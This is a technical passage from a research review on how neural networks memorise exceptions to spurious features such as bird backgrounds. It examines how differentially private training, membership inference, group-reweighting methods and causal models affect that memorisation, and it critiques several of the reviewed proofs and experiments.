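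Many solutions fit a training set perfectly, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the one that memorises the fewest examples. In the bird dataset, a network that uses the background has to memorise the 50 exceptions, while a network that uses shape has to memorise the birds whose shape is misleading. If shape is misleading in 3% of the photographs, as for Model C, the second network has only 30 to memorise, and the hypothesis predicts that training will favour shape. At 10%, it has 100 to memorise, and the prediction changes to the background.

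Their simulations had 3,000 training examples, of which 300 were exceptions. The core and spurious features each consisted of 100 noisy numbers, but the noise in the core feature had 100 times the variance. By our calculation, the best classifier based on the core feature would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480. The spurious feature misleads on few examples besides the 300 exceptions, so a model that uses it has fewer to memorise. Large models used it and had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

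Sagawa and colleagues changed the data and got the results that the hypothesis predicts. When half the examples were exceptions, large models did better on the worst group than small ones. Increasing model size hurt performance on that group only if the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. When they replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, increasing model size no longer hurt performance.

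They also prove a version for linear classifiers. Among the classifiers that fit all the data with a fixed safety margin, training approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each memorised example adds to that sum, which grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisy core feature. The theorem is for an extreme case, in which at most 1 example in 2,001 is an exception.

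The size of the weights a classifier needs seems to be a better guide to which feature it learns than the number of examples it must memorise. In the proof by Bayat and colleagues, the core feature is perfectly reliable, so a classifier that used it would have nothing to memorise. The trained classifier still relies on the spurious feature, because the core feature is weaker and needs larger weights. Suppose the core feature has length 1, the spurious feature has length 5 and each example's details have squared length L². The sum of squared weights is then 1 for the core feature. For the spurious feature it is 0.04, plus 4/L² for each memorised exception. With 50 exceptions, the spurious feature gives the smaller sum if L² is above about 210.

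Memorising gets harder as the number of exceptions grows, and with 5,000 of them, L² would have to be about 21,000. The theorem by Bayat and colleagues includes no condition on the number of exceptions, but it seems to need one, because a linear classifier can't memorise far more exceptions than it has example-specific numbers.

This also explains why discarding data can help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded usual examples until all groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of CelebA's training data. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything. With fewer usual examples, a model that relies on the core feature has less to memorise. Giving the exceptions more weight has no such effect on a large network, and in the linear case it doesn't change the final classifier.

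### Removing the memorised exceptions

If we could delete the memorised details from Model B, it should lose accuracy on the training exceptions and stay just as inaccurate on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. For each group, the researchers found the neurons (here, channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image) whose weights had the largest gradients, zeroed out up to three of them, and measured the change in training accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points on the two large groups, but by up to 11.96 on the small groups.

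You et al. also removed the neurons with the largest weights and compared the effects on training and test images. For waterbirds on land, removing three neurons changed training accuracy by 10.72 points but test accuracy by only 0.31, as we would expect if those neurons stored individual photographs. However, this group has only 56 training images, so the change in training accuracy amounts to six photographs. For landbirds on water, accuracy changed by 1.63 points in training and 2.17 in testing, which gives no sign of memorisation.

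The network had also not memorised most of its exceptions to begin with. Its training accuracy was 69.64% for waterbirds on land and 47.83% for landbirds on water, only 12 or 13 points above its test accuracy for the same groups. The experiment therefore shows that a few neurons can matter a great deal for a handful of exceptions, but it doesn't show where a network like Model B would store all its exceptions.

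You et al. then trained the network further to produce similar internal features with and without 0.01% of its neurons. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. But they also changed the loss function, and with the standard loss the gain was 7.3 points instead of 16.9. The method also puts more emphasis on badly predicted examples, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from preventing memorisation.

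Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, ran a more direct test on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, makes up about 1% of the training photographs. For each of a sample of these photographs, they removed neurons from an ordinary network until its prediction flipped, choosing neurons that had little effect on its other predictions. This improved test accuracy on the worst group in about 75% of cases.

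FairDropout limits memorisation to neurons chosen in advance. In the CelebA experiment, a fifth of the neurons in one layer were general and took part in training on every photograph. Each photograph also used its own fixed random fifth of the remaining neurons. After training, Nanfack and Belilovsky switched off all but the general neurons, which raised worst-group accuracy from about 45% to about 80%. On a benchmark of five datasets, where no method had group labels for training or tuning, FairDropout improved on ordinary training by 2 to 20 points.

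Everything else in the network stayed the same, so the comparison is convincing evidence that something in the switched-off neurons harmed the predictions. But the harm doesn't quite match the mechanism described above. Deleting the memorised details from Model B would give Model A, which does no better on new exceptions. For accuracy to rise to 80%, the general neurons must already have learned much about hair colour. Earlier research that Nanfack and Belilovsky cite also found that networks learn core features alongside spurious ones in ordinary training. In their benchmark, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.6% to 89.0%. Memorising may therefore make a real network rely less on the core feature, even if the network can still detect it. These networks had also learned general image features from ImageNet before training on either dataset.

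Switching off the neurons may also have removed part of the spurious feature itself, along with details of individual photographs. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs, so each of these neurons was trained on about 32,500 of them, which is easily enough to learn a shared feature such as gender.

### Spurious features that only a few examples carry

Besides memorising the exceptions to a common spurious feature, a network can learn a rare one from a few examples that happen to carry it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave other pictures with pink backgrounds a higher probability of showing Blair, so an outsider could guess that the training set included a picture of him against pink.

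To test how few examples can teach a model a spurious feature, researchers added a pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a few training images of one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. When the pattern was strong noise covering the whole image, one to three training images with the pattern among 50,000 or more were enough for a clear effect. Natural features can have the same effect. In a dataset of objects photographed in different settings, ten training images of one object in a particular setting significantly increased how often the model mistook other objects in that setting for it in five of nine trials.

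Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. When only a few training images were marked, membership inference was also generally more accurate for them than for the others. Yang and colleagues found that larger networks did not always learn these patterns more easily, contrary to what Sagawa and colleagues found for common spurious features.

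Adding noise to the input images and penalising large weights each reduced the effect with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it. Clipping gradients helped only when it also reduced accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that a small group's clipped gradients can still slowly change a network when no noise is added.

Yang and colleagues mention differential privacy as a provable remedy, and the group bound supports this claim for features this rare. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, three marked images can change the probability of any prediction by at most 0.15, so a guarantee this strict prevents a network from learning much from them. At ε = 1, the limit rises to 0.91.

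In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) analyse features that have no relation to the label. Each training image consists of a core part, which determines the label, and an unrelated background. After training, they show the model the background of a training image with a different or blank core part. If the output still correlates with the original image's label, the model has memorised a link between that background and the label.

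For a model that is linear in a fixed set of features and fits its training data perfectly, they show that

output on the background = output without training on that image + F · S.

Here S is how much the model's output on a full training image changes when that image is added to the training set, much like a memorisation score for numerical outputs. The feature alignment F measures how similar the background alone is to the full image in the model's features, after subtracting what the other training images explain. If F = 0.3 and training on an image changes the model's output on that image by 1, the output on its background alone changes by 0.3.

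Since the model fits every training image, S is exactly the error it would have made on that image without training on it. If F is about the same for all images, the covariance between the label and the output on the background is therefore at most

F · √(test error) · √(variance of the label),

where the test error is the average squared error on new data. With F = 0.3 and a label variance of 1, the limit is 0.15 for a test error of 0.25 and 0.06 for a test error of 0.04. Memorisation of unrelated backgrounds therefore weakens as the model generalises better. Bombari and Mondelli prove that F is close to a constant in two simplified models of neural networks, and they report that their predictions also hold for standard networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

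The background in the bird dataset predicts the label, so the result does not apply to it, and a model can have low test error while still relying on the background.

### Two opposite predictions for private training

For common spurious features, private training could affect the mechanism in two opposite ways. First, it could make the network rely more on the core feature, shape. The noise in DP-SGD makes single exceptions hard to memorise, so their errors remain and keep pushing the network towards shape.

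The second prediction is that the network will rely more on the background, because clipping reduces the influence of the exceptions. Suppose we add clipping, with a threshold C of 0.1, to the linear classifier from the beginning of this section, and that the length of each photograph's gradient equals the error on it. The classifier again uses only the background and is confident enough that the pushes on the background cancel.

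| | No clipping | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the background | 95% | 99.5% |
| Push from the exceptions, away from the background | 47.5 | 5 |
| Push from all photographs, towards shape | 95 | 10 |
| Push towards the details of one exception | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The push towards shape is still 100 times the push towards one exception's details, so clipping doesn't favour memorising over shape in this example. But clipping makes the classifier more confident in the background and reduces the push towards shape to about a tenth. At the same learning rate, the classifier would need roughly ten times as many steps to learn as much about shape. More steps require more noise or a larger privacy budget, so private training may well stop before the classifier has learned much about shape, and the result would resemble Model A.

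Research on ordinary training offers some support for both predictions. In Bayat and colleagues' simulation without example-specific features, the model couldn't memorise and moved to the core feature. But the core feature fully predicted the label there, and training continued until the model fitted the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' small networks had little capacity to memorise, but they did well on exceptions only when the exceptions had extra weight. The penalty on large parameters kept a Waterbirds network from fitting its exceptions, but it also lowered the network's worst-group accuracy. Preventing memorisation therefore doesn't seem to be enough if the exceptions have too little influence on training, and clipping reduces their influence further.

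Clipping can reduce the influence of the exceptions on training at any privacy budget ε, but the privacy guarantee rules out memorisation only when ε is small. At ε = 8, a private model could therefore memorise some of the exceptions and still rely more on the background than an ordinary model does.

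## Whether private models rely more or less on spurious features

Private training could move a model towards the core feature, because exceptions that it can't memorise keep producing errors, or towards the spurious feature, because clipping weakens the exceptions' influence. Few experiments test these predictions directly. Most measure how accurate a private model is on exceptions or how much it reveals about them, and both can change even if the model still relies on the same features. Results so far suggest that privacy alone does not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, but it can make a simple remedy, training more often on the exceptions, much more effective.

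### Exceptions are the easiest examples to detect

Zhang and colleagues tested whether membership inference succeeds more often on exceptions. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 types of land use as labels. The spurious feature in FMoW is the continent. For instance, 36% of the African images show single-unit residential areas, so a network can guess that label from the location. (For CelebA, they describe gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature, the reverse of the usual task, but blond men are the exceptions either way.)

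Their attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. Train 16 or 32 "shadow" models that imitate the target model, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each photograph, collect the shadow models' confidence in the right label. Fit one normal distribution to the models that trained on the photograph and another to those that did not.
3. Query the target model and compute how much better the first distribution fits its confidence than the second.

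If the ratio is high enough, the attacker concludes that the photograph was in the training set. Zhang and colleagues mostly set the threshold so that the attacker would wrongly conclude this for only 0.1% of the photographs outside the training set. Each half of Waterbirds had only 28 waterbirds on land, too few to measure such a small rate, so they used about 3% there.

On Waterbirds, the attack detected 30.9% of the waterbirds on land in the training set, but only 3.1% of the landbirds on land. Guessing would also detect about 3%, so the attack was almost no better than chance on the usual landbird photographs. On CelebA, it detected 4.6% of the blond men and 0.27% of the least exposed group. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold difference, though these averages give a ratio of 17.

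The reported difference is about fourfold in both text datasets, but the one in CivilComments means little because the attack detected only 0.44% of the 304 training comments in the most exposed group, which is one or two comments. Across all thresholds, the attack did about as well as random guessing on every group in that dataset.

The exceptions also belong to the smallest groups, so they might be exposed because they are rare and not because of the spurious feature. In FMoW with all 62 classes, the African images were no more exposed than the others. When Zhang and colleagues merged the classes into 16 and then 4, exposure stayed at about 6% for the African images but fell for the other groups. Those groups include Oceania, which has almost as few images as Africa, so group size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

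Zhang and colleagues also used the shadow models to estimate memorisation. They measured how far training on an example shifts the model's confidence in that example's label, relative to how much that confidence varies between models. Exceptions had higher memorisation estimates in every dataset but FMoW. This fits the account in which a network learns the spurious feature and then memorises the examples that contradict it.

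### Better accuracy on exceptions with the same exposure

If exceptions are exposed because the model relies on a spurious feature, reducing that reliance should protect them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on data with groups of equal size.

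The table gives the worst group's test accuracy and the exposure of the most exposed exceptions, meaning the share of them that the attack detected.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DRO | Accuracy, DFR | Exposure, ordinary | Exposure, DRO | Exposure, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 34.3% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | 42.7% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
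| MultiNLI | 61.8% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Worst-group accuracy more than doubled on Waterbirds and about doubled on CelebA, but exposure hardly changed. On FMoW, DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy at all, and DFR improved it by only 1.4 points. The shadow models were always trained in the ordinary way. That mismatch would tend to weaken the attack on DRO and DFR models, so it can't explain why these models looked just as exposed.

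Zhang and colleagues conclude that the robust methods leave memorisation largely unaffected, but this depends on how memorisation is defined. A group's average label memorisation score equals the gap between its training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the worst group's gap was about 16 points under both ordinary training and DRO, but on CelebA, DRO reduced it from 20.2 points to 5.7. If blond men were the worst group on CelebA under both methods, DRO greatly reduced the memorisation of their labels while leaving them just as exposed to LiRA. This is possible because LiRA uses the model's confidence, which can reveal a training example even when the model would have predicted its label correctly without training on it.

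They also compared the features inside ordinary and DRO models. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two networks arrange the same examples relative to one another. It is 1 if the arrangements match up to rotation and scale, and it was near 0 for networks trained on different datasets. An ordinary network and a DRO network were about as similar as two networks trained with the same method. DRO therefore seems to change how a network uses its features much more than which features it contains. DFR's success supports this, since DFR retrains only the last layer and can't add features to the earlier ones.

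The measure is coarse, however. It mostly reflects the directions in which examples differ most, so a small change in an important feature might barely affect it. A private network could also look similar to an ordinary one on this measure and still rely more on the background.

### The same attack on private models

Zhang and colleagues then trained private models on Waterbirds and CelebA at ε = 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128. They used ConvNeXt networks because ResNet-50 adjusts each example using statistics from the whole batch, which is incompatible with DP-SGD. The CelebA network was pretrained on ImageNet, but the Waterbirds network started from random parameters because ImageNet contains some of the same bird photographs, and pretraining on them would have invalidated the privacy guarantee.

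On CelebA, the private model was least accurate at ε = 1, and looser privacy budgets improved both average and worst-group accuracy. Stricter budgets protected the most exposed group better. On Waterbirds, looser budgets did not improve worst-group accuracy in the same way, and exposure stayed about the same from ε = 1 to ε = 128.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which is plausible, but the two experiments also use different datasets. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, and a larger dataset strengthens the signal from shared features relative to the same noise. Training a CelebA network from random parameters would help separate the two causes, as would pretraining a Waterbirds network on images that exclude the overlapping birds.

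The attack on the private models may also have missed some of the leakage, because its shadow models were trained without privacy. Suppose an ordinary network gives an exception 90% confidence after training on it and 20% otherwise, while a private network gives 30% and 20%. Both private values are close to what an ordinary network gives an example it has never seen, so the attack would treat them alike. Private shadow models could reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that the best shadow models for an attack need not share the target's architecture, but all the models in that comparison used ordinary training.

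The privacy guarantee limits every attack, however well the attacker chooses the shadow models. The detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With 0.1% false alarms, the limit is about 0.27% at ε = 1, 0.74% at ε = 2 and 5.5% at ε = 4. Under ordinary training on CelebA, the detection rate is about 0.27% for the least exposed group and 4.6% for blond men. The guarantee would rule out the rate for blond men at ε = 1 or 2, but not at ε = 4.

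These experiments don't show which features the private models used, because Zhang and colleagues measured feature similarity only for ordinary and DRO models. The low worst-group accuracy on CelebA at ε = 1 is what we would expect if private models relied more on the spurious feature. But average accuracy was also lowest at ε = 1, so the model may have learned less overall.

### Why extra training on exceptions works under privacy

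As Kulynych and colleagues point out, the theorem that a private model behaves similarly on training and test data also applies to how its predictions change when someone alters the input. So we could paste the training birds onto different backgrounds and measure how often a private model's predictions change. At small ε, the expected rate would be nearly the same for new birds. In an ordinary model, memorised details could hide its reliance on the background if we tested it only on training photographs.

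The theorem also helps to explain when extra training on the exceptions works. If usual photographs and exceptions are equally common in every batch, the background predicts the right label only half the time and no longer helps the model. A large ordinary network can still memorise the exceptions, however often they appear, but a private network at small ε can't. It must either learn a feature that also works for new exceptions or keep making errors.

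Kulynych and colleagues observed this difference on CelebA. Ordinary networks had a large gap between training and test accuracy for blond men, and oversampling small groups had little effect. With DP-SGD, the gap was small but grew with ε, and oversampling improved accuracy for blond men.

Kulynych and colleagues' algorithm, DP-IS-SGD, is DP-SGD with unequal sampling rates. If there are m groups and a group makes up a share q of the data, each of its examples enters a batch with probability p/(mq), where p is the average sampling rate, so on average every group contributes equally to a batch. The privacy guarantee has to cover the examples sampled most often, so they calculate it as if every example were sampled at the highest rate.

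The table applies this to the 950 usual bird photographs and 50 exceptions, treating them as two groups with p = 2%. It keeps the number of steps and the privacy budget fixed, and uses the earlier approximation that the noise must grow in proportion to the sampling rate. Pulls are in units of the clipping threshold.

| | DP-SGD | DP-IS-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate, usual photographs | 2% | 1.05% |
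| Sampling rate, exceptions | 2% | 20% |
| Usual photographs in an average batch | 19 | 10 |
| Exceptions in an average batch | 1 | 10 |
| Noise | σ | 10σ |
| Largest pull relative to noise, usual photographs | 19/σ | 1/σ |
| Largest pull relative to noise, exceptions | 1/σ | 1/σ |

The exceptions and the usual photographs become equal only because the usual ones lose 95% of their influence relative to the noise, while the exceptions gain none. The model also learns the bird's shape more slowly, since all 20 photographs in a batch can contribute to learning it but the noise is ten times as large. These drawbacks are greater for smaller groups. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, so the algorithm would sample them about 29 times as often as the average photograph.

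On CelebA, with privacy budgets between ε = 2 and ε = 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with DP-SGD, but average accuracy was about 8 points lower. The gap also narrowed on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs with a very small minority group, but average accuracy fell sharply. Kulynych and colleagues think the likely reason is the high sampling rate and the privacy loss that comes with it.

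A reduction of 40 to 60 points means the gap under plain DP-SGD must have been at least that large. The ordinary CelebA network that Zhang and colleagues trained had a similar gap, with 95.8% accuracy on average and 42.7% on the worst group. The two studies used different training set-ups, so we can't say whether privacy widened the gap. But privacy alone clearly did not make the model as accurate on blond men as on everyone else.

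The comparison between DP-SGD and DP-IS-SGD is probably the best evidence here of a change in the features a model relies on. The DP-IS-SGD model recognised blond men much better, even though it had the same privacy budget and at least as much noise per step. DP-SGD therefore did not fail on blond men only because privacy noise kept the model from detecting hair colour.

Another possible explanation is that equal sampling raises the share of photographs showing blond people from about 15%, in the usual version of the task, to half. A model trained on this mix will call more people blond, which by itself makes it more accurate on blond men and less accurate on the much larger dark-haired groups. The 8-point drop in average accuracy suggests that this explains some of the improvement. A fairer test would sample the exceptions more often while keeping the labels in their original proportions.

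### Is it the privacy or the noise?

Kulynych and colleagues also compared methods for improving worst-group accuracy when privacy is not a goal. The baselines penalised large parameters and stopped training at the point with the best results on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four methods. UTKFace is a dataset of face photographs.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
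|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, penalty | 73.0% | 86.3% | 41.8% | 57.4% | 67.9% |
| Equal sampling, penalty | 82.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 86.0% | 82.5% | 51.4% | 70.4% | 72.3% |
| Equal sampling, gradient noise only | 84.9% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 70.8% |

DP-IS-SGD did better than equal sampling with a penalty on three datasets and much worse on iNaturalist. A version that adds gradient noise but does not clip, and so has no privacy guarantee, did better than equal sampling with a penalty on four datasets. Several of these differences are smaller than one percentage point, and only the CelebA figures are averages over several data splits. A non-private method that gives small groups more weight in the loss reached 89.0% on CelebA, so good results do not require privacy.

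The noise-only results suggest that some of the benefit comes from gradient noise rather than the limit on each example's influence. They also fit the idea that clipping is what hurts exceptions. But the noise-only method could use whatever amount of noise worked best, whereas DP-IS-SGD's noise also determines its privacy budget. Running DP-IS-SGD with and without clipping at the same noise level would isolate the effect of clipping.

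Kulynych and colleagues also address a 2022 theorem by other researchers that seems to conflict with their results. Under the theorem, a private model must make some minimum error on small groups, but that minimum vanishes for groups of more than 100 examples, even at ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a private model learning to label CelebA's 1,387 blond men, though it could matter for the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

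### Private training favours fewer and simpler features

Experiments on model design give indirect evidence about features. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) compared two ways of classifying images privately. One used DP-SGD to train a whole neural network, which had to learn its own features. The other computed features with fixed mathematical filters and privately trained only a linear classifier on them. At moderate privacy budgets, the linear classifier was significantly more accurate.

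The fixed filters use no training data, so they don't reduce privacy. Private networks did better than these filters only with much more data or with features from similar public images. Non-private networks learn better features than the filters from the same images, so the result shows that DP-SGD made the networks' own features worse, as well as making the final classifier noisier.

Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022), in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection in Differentially Private Machine Learning*, study when a private model should use fewer features. They analyse a linear model with normal noise added to its trained coefficients. In the simplest case, the model would predict an example exactly without the noise. If the noise on each coefficient has standard deviation s, keeping a feature with value x and coefficient θ adds s²x² to the expected squared error. Dropping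 the feature adds θ²x² instead, because the model loses that feature's contribution. Dropping it therefore reduces the expected error whenever |θ| is smaller than s.

This rule applies equally to core and spurious features. Suppose the background has a coefficient of 2, the bird's shape has a coefficient of 0.5, both have values of 1 or −1, and s = 1. On data from the same source as the training data, the private model does better if it drops the shape and keeps the background. Under a looser privacy budget with s = 0.3, it should keep both. DP-SGD adds noise during training, so the rule may not hold exactly for neural networks, but the rule has the same consequence as the feature-to-noise ratio in the earlier theory.

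Bao and colleagues found that using a small subset of features rather than all of them raised accuracy under private training by 11.5 percentage points on a breast cancer dataset. Sometimes even a random subset did better than the full set. Simpler networks could also have an advantage. On CIFAR-10, they compared two networks, one with 32 times as many parameters as the other. The larger network was 11.8 points more accurate under ordinary training but 3.5 points less accurate under DP-SGD with the same ε.

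In both studies, the researchers chose the features or the network and then measured accuracy. The results show that private training makes complicated features harder to learn, but not whether DP-SGD would favour the core feature or the spurious one if a model could use either. We should expect it to favour whichever is simpler. That is often the spurious feature, such as a background colour or a hospital's metal token, but it can be the core feature.

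### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on public data removes much of this disadvantage, because the network starts with features learned without privacy noise. Private fine-tuning then mainly has to set the weight of each feature. DFR shows that reweighting existing features can help a lot, since non-private training of the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 34% to 78%.

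A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes private fine-tuning of large vision models that matched the practical performance of earlier non-private systems. The accuracy gaps between groups were no larger than in non-private models of comparable accuracy. By contrast, in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, private training usually reduced accuracy more for small groups. The difference between these results suggests that some of the earlier disparity came from training private models badly, and that a well-trained private model need not be any worse for small groups than a comparable non-private one.

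Two models can use different features even if they have the same accuracy in every group. Matching overall accuracy is still a good idea, because it removes the simplest reason for a private model to do worse on exceptions.

Pretraining also changes which of the two predictions is more likely to matter. If a network already has a good shape feature, a few noisy steps may be enough for it to start using that feature. Without pretraining, it has to learn the feature from weak, clipped gradients, while the background remains easy to learn. We therefore expect privacy to increase reliance on spurious features most in networks trained from random parameters. Pretraining can't prevent the problem entirely, because the exceptions still have little influence on the weight the network gives each feature. Its benefit depends on how closely the public features match the private data, as the theory of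 public pretraining predicts.

### Robustness to adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often invisibly, so that a model mislabels it. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek et al., 2020) found that private networks can in some settings be more vulnerable to such attacks than ordinary ones. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) found that they can also be more robust, given well-chosen training settings and pretraining on public data. The effect therefore seems to depend more on how the model is trained than on privacy. Gradient noise can help even without a privacy guarantee. When Kulynych and colleagues added it to adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, the gap between training and test accuracy on such images fell from about 30 percentage points to less than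 10. A small amount of noise also improved the test accuracy. But a network can resist tiny changes to an image and still depend on its background, so these results don't settle whether private models rely more or less on spurious features.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Waterbirds is a good starting point for a better experiment, because researchers can paste the same bird onto any background. Take the earlier case of an ordinary model that correctly labels 60% of new waterbirds on land and a private model that labels 40%. Pasting the same birds onto water shows what the missing 20 points mean. In this invented example, the private model could turn out in two ways:

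| | Birds on water | Same birds on land | Effect of the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Private model that relies more on the background | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Private model that is only less accurate | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

A larger background effect would not prove that privacy itself increases reliance on the background. Networks tend to learn strong spurious features first, and private training is slow, so a private model may resemble an ordinary one whose training stopped early. Researchers could save copies of the ordinary model throughout training and compare the private model with the copy that matches its accuracy on birds with their usual background. If both depend equally on the background, privacy has only slowed learning. If the private model depends on it more, a more likely cause is the limit on how much the exceptions can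 influence training.

Researchers should also retrain the last layer of each network on public images with balanced backgrounds. If the private network then does well on waterbirds on land, it had learned the bird's shape but given it too little weight. If it still does badly, it probably never learned a usable shape feature. Measuring similarity between the private and ordinary networks would add some information, but the results for DRO show that two networks can score as similar and still perform very differently on exceptions.

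Finally, the experiment should compare models trained with clipping only, noise only and both, each with and without pretraining on images that exclude the test birds. If clipping alone increases the background effect, that supports the prediction that clipping reduces the influence of the exceptions. If clipping and noise together reduce the effect, compared with an ordinary model of equal accuracy, that supports the opposite prediction, that exceptions the model can't memorise push it towards shape. Both could be true at different privacy budgets, so the experiment should include at least one ε below 1, where the guarantee restricts memorisation, and one near 8, where it hardly does.

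## Whether models built on causal features leak less about their training data

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) argue in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* that a model that uses only causal features reveals less about its training data. A cause predicts the label the same way everywhere, so a model built on causes should depend less on the particular dataset it learned from.

One argument that causal models leak less about their training data rests on a theorem and a set of attacks. Under the theorem, a causal model gets a smaller ε than an ordinary model for the same amount of noise, but the proof has a gap. The attacks work against ordinary networks and mostly fail against causal models, but most of that difference seems to come from how the experiments chose the examples outside the training set.

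### From a causal graph to a smaller ε

The argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to each variable it directly causes. The label's parents are the variables with an arrow into it. Suppose the label is a lung disease caused by smoking and a certain gene. The disease causes a cough, and the smokers in the dataset also drink more coffee. The label's parents are smoking and the gene. Tople and colleagues call a model causal if it uses only the parents, and associational if it can use every input, including the cough and the coffee.

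The cough may be the best single predictor of the disease. But if another hospital gives its patients cough medicine before examining them, the cough predicts less there, while smoking and the gene still cause the disease as before. The proof uses this stability as follows:

1. Compare a model's loss on its training data with its loss on data from another source, where only the relation between the label and its parents has to stay the same. The upper bound on the increase has four parts: the usual generalisation gap, a measure of how much the two sources differ for the models under consideration, and the losses, on the old source and on the new one, of the model that was best for the old source. If the parents fully determine the label, the bound is no higher for causal models than for associational ones. If chance also affects the label, the comparison holds only for the least favourable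 new source.
2. Consider the worst single new example. We can change a patient's cough and coffee consumption while keeping the gene, the smoking and the disease the same. The causal model's prediction stays the same, but the associational model's prediction can get worse. The largest possible loss is therefore at least as high for the associational model.
3. Swap one training example for a new one and train again. A lemma concludes that, given enough data, the causal model's parameters move no further in the worst case than the associational model's. This largest movement is the learner's sensitivity, Δ.
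4. Add random noise of scale b, drawn from a Laplace distribution, to every parameter. This gives differential privacy with ε = Δ/b, so with equal noise the less sensitive learner has the smaller ε. With b = 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.5 gives ε = 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2 gives ε = 0.4.

A related theorem covers a method in which many models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the label of a new example. The method adds noise to the vote counts. One training example can change only one vote, which matters less when the majority is large. Tople and colleagues argue that causal models agree with each other more often in the worst case, which gives a smaller ε.

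### Gaps in the proof

The main problem is in step 3. The lemma assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least λ. It also assumes that the loss on one example changes by at most ρ times the movement of the parameters. With n training examples, the proof reaches

(Δ of the causal learner)² ≤ 8ρ/(λn) · (Δ of the associational learner).

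The proof that the causal learner is less sensitive requires Δ to be at least 8ρ/(λn). Tople and colleagues assume this holds once n is large enough. By our calculation, however, the same assumptions limit the sensitivity of every learner, causal or not, to 4ρ/(λn). Both numbers fall at the same rate as n grows, so n is never large enough. The lemma may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it, and the result on ε depends on the lemma.

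For linear models with a penalty on the squared weights, a different argument leads to the same conclusion. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including those in which all the non-causal inputs are zero. On those datasets both learners produce the same model, so the associational learner's worst case is at least as bad as the causal learner's. But the same argument applies to a model that uses only the cough and the coffee, so it shows a benefit from using fewer inputs, whether or not they are causes. Much of step 1 also applies to any restriction on the inputs, which can only lower the limits on the generalisation gap and on the difference between the sources. Causes differ from other inputs in that the best causal model for the old source is also the best causal model for the new one.

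The lemma also covers fewer swaps than differential privacy does. The new example has to obey the causal relation, whereas differential privacy allows any replacement. If smoking and the gene fully determine the disease, a patient with a wrong diagnosis on file breaks the relation, and the smaller ε doesn't cover that patient. Mislabelled examples are among those that ordinary models memorise most. (If chance affects the label and every outcome is possible, the restriction excludes much less.)

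The inputs must also include all the causes. If the dataset doesn't record the gene, the link between smoking and the disease depends on how many smokers carry the gene, which can differ between hospitals.

The theorem has little bearing on neural networks trained with DP-SGD, because their loss is generally not strongly convex and clipping caps each example's contribution at C whatever the inputs are. A causal network and an associational one trained with the same noise, sampling rate and number of steps therefore get the same ε. Any advantage of the causal network would have to be higher accuracy or leakage further below the limit set by the guarantee.

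### Attacks on tabular data and coloured digits

For their main experiments, Tople and colleagues generated four tabular datasets from published causal graphs with known probabilities, so they knew the label's true parents. The causal model estimated the probability of each label for every combination of the parents' values. The associational model was a neural network that used all the other variables.

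The attacker trained a small network to recognise members of the training set from the target model's confidence scores. Half of the test cases were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The non-members came either from the same source as the training data or from one in which the researchers had randomly changed the input probabilities but kept the relation between the label and its parents.

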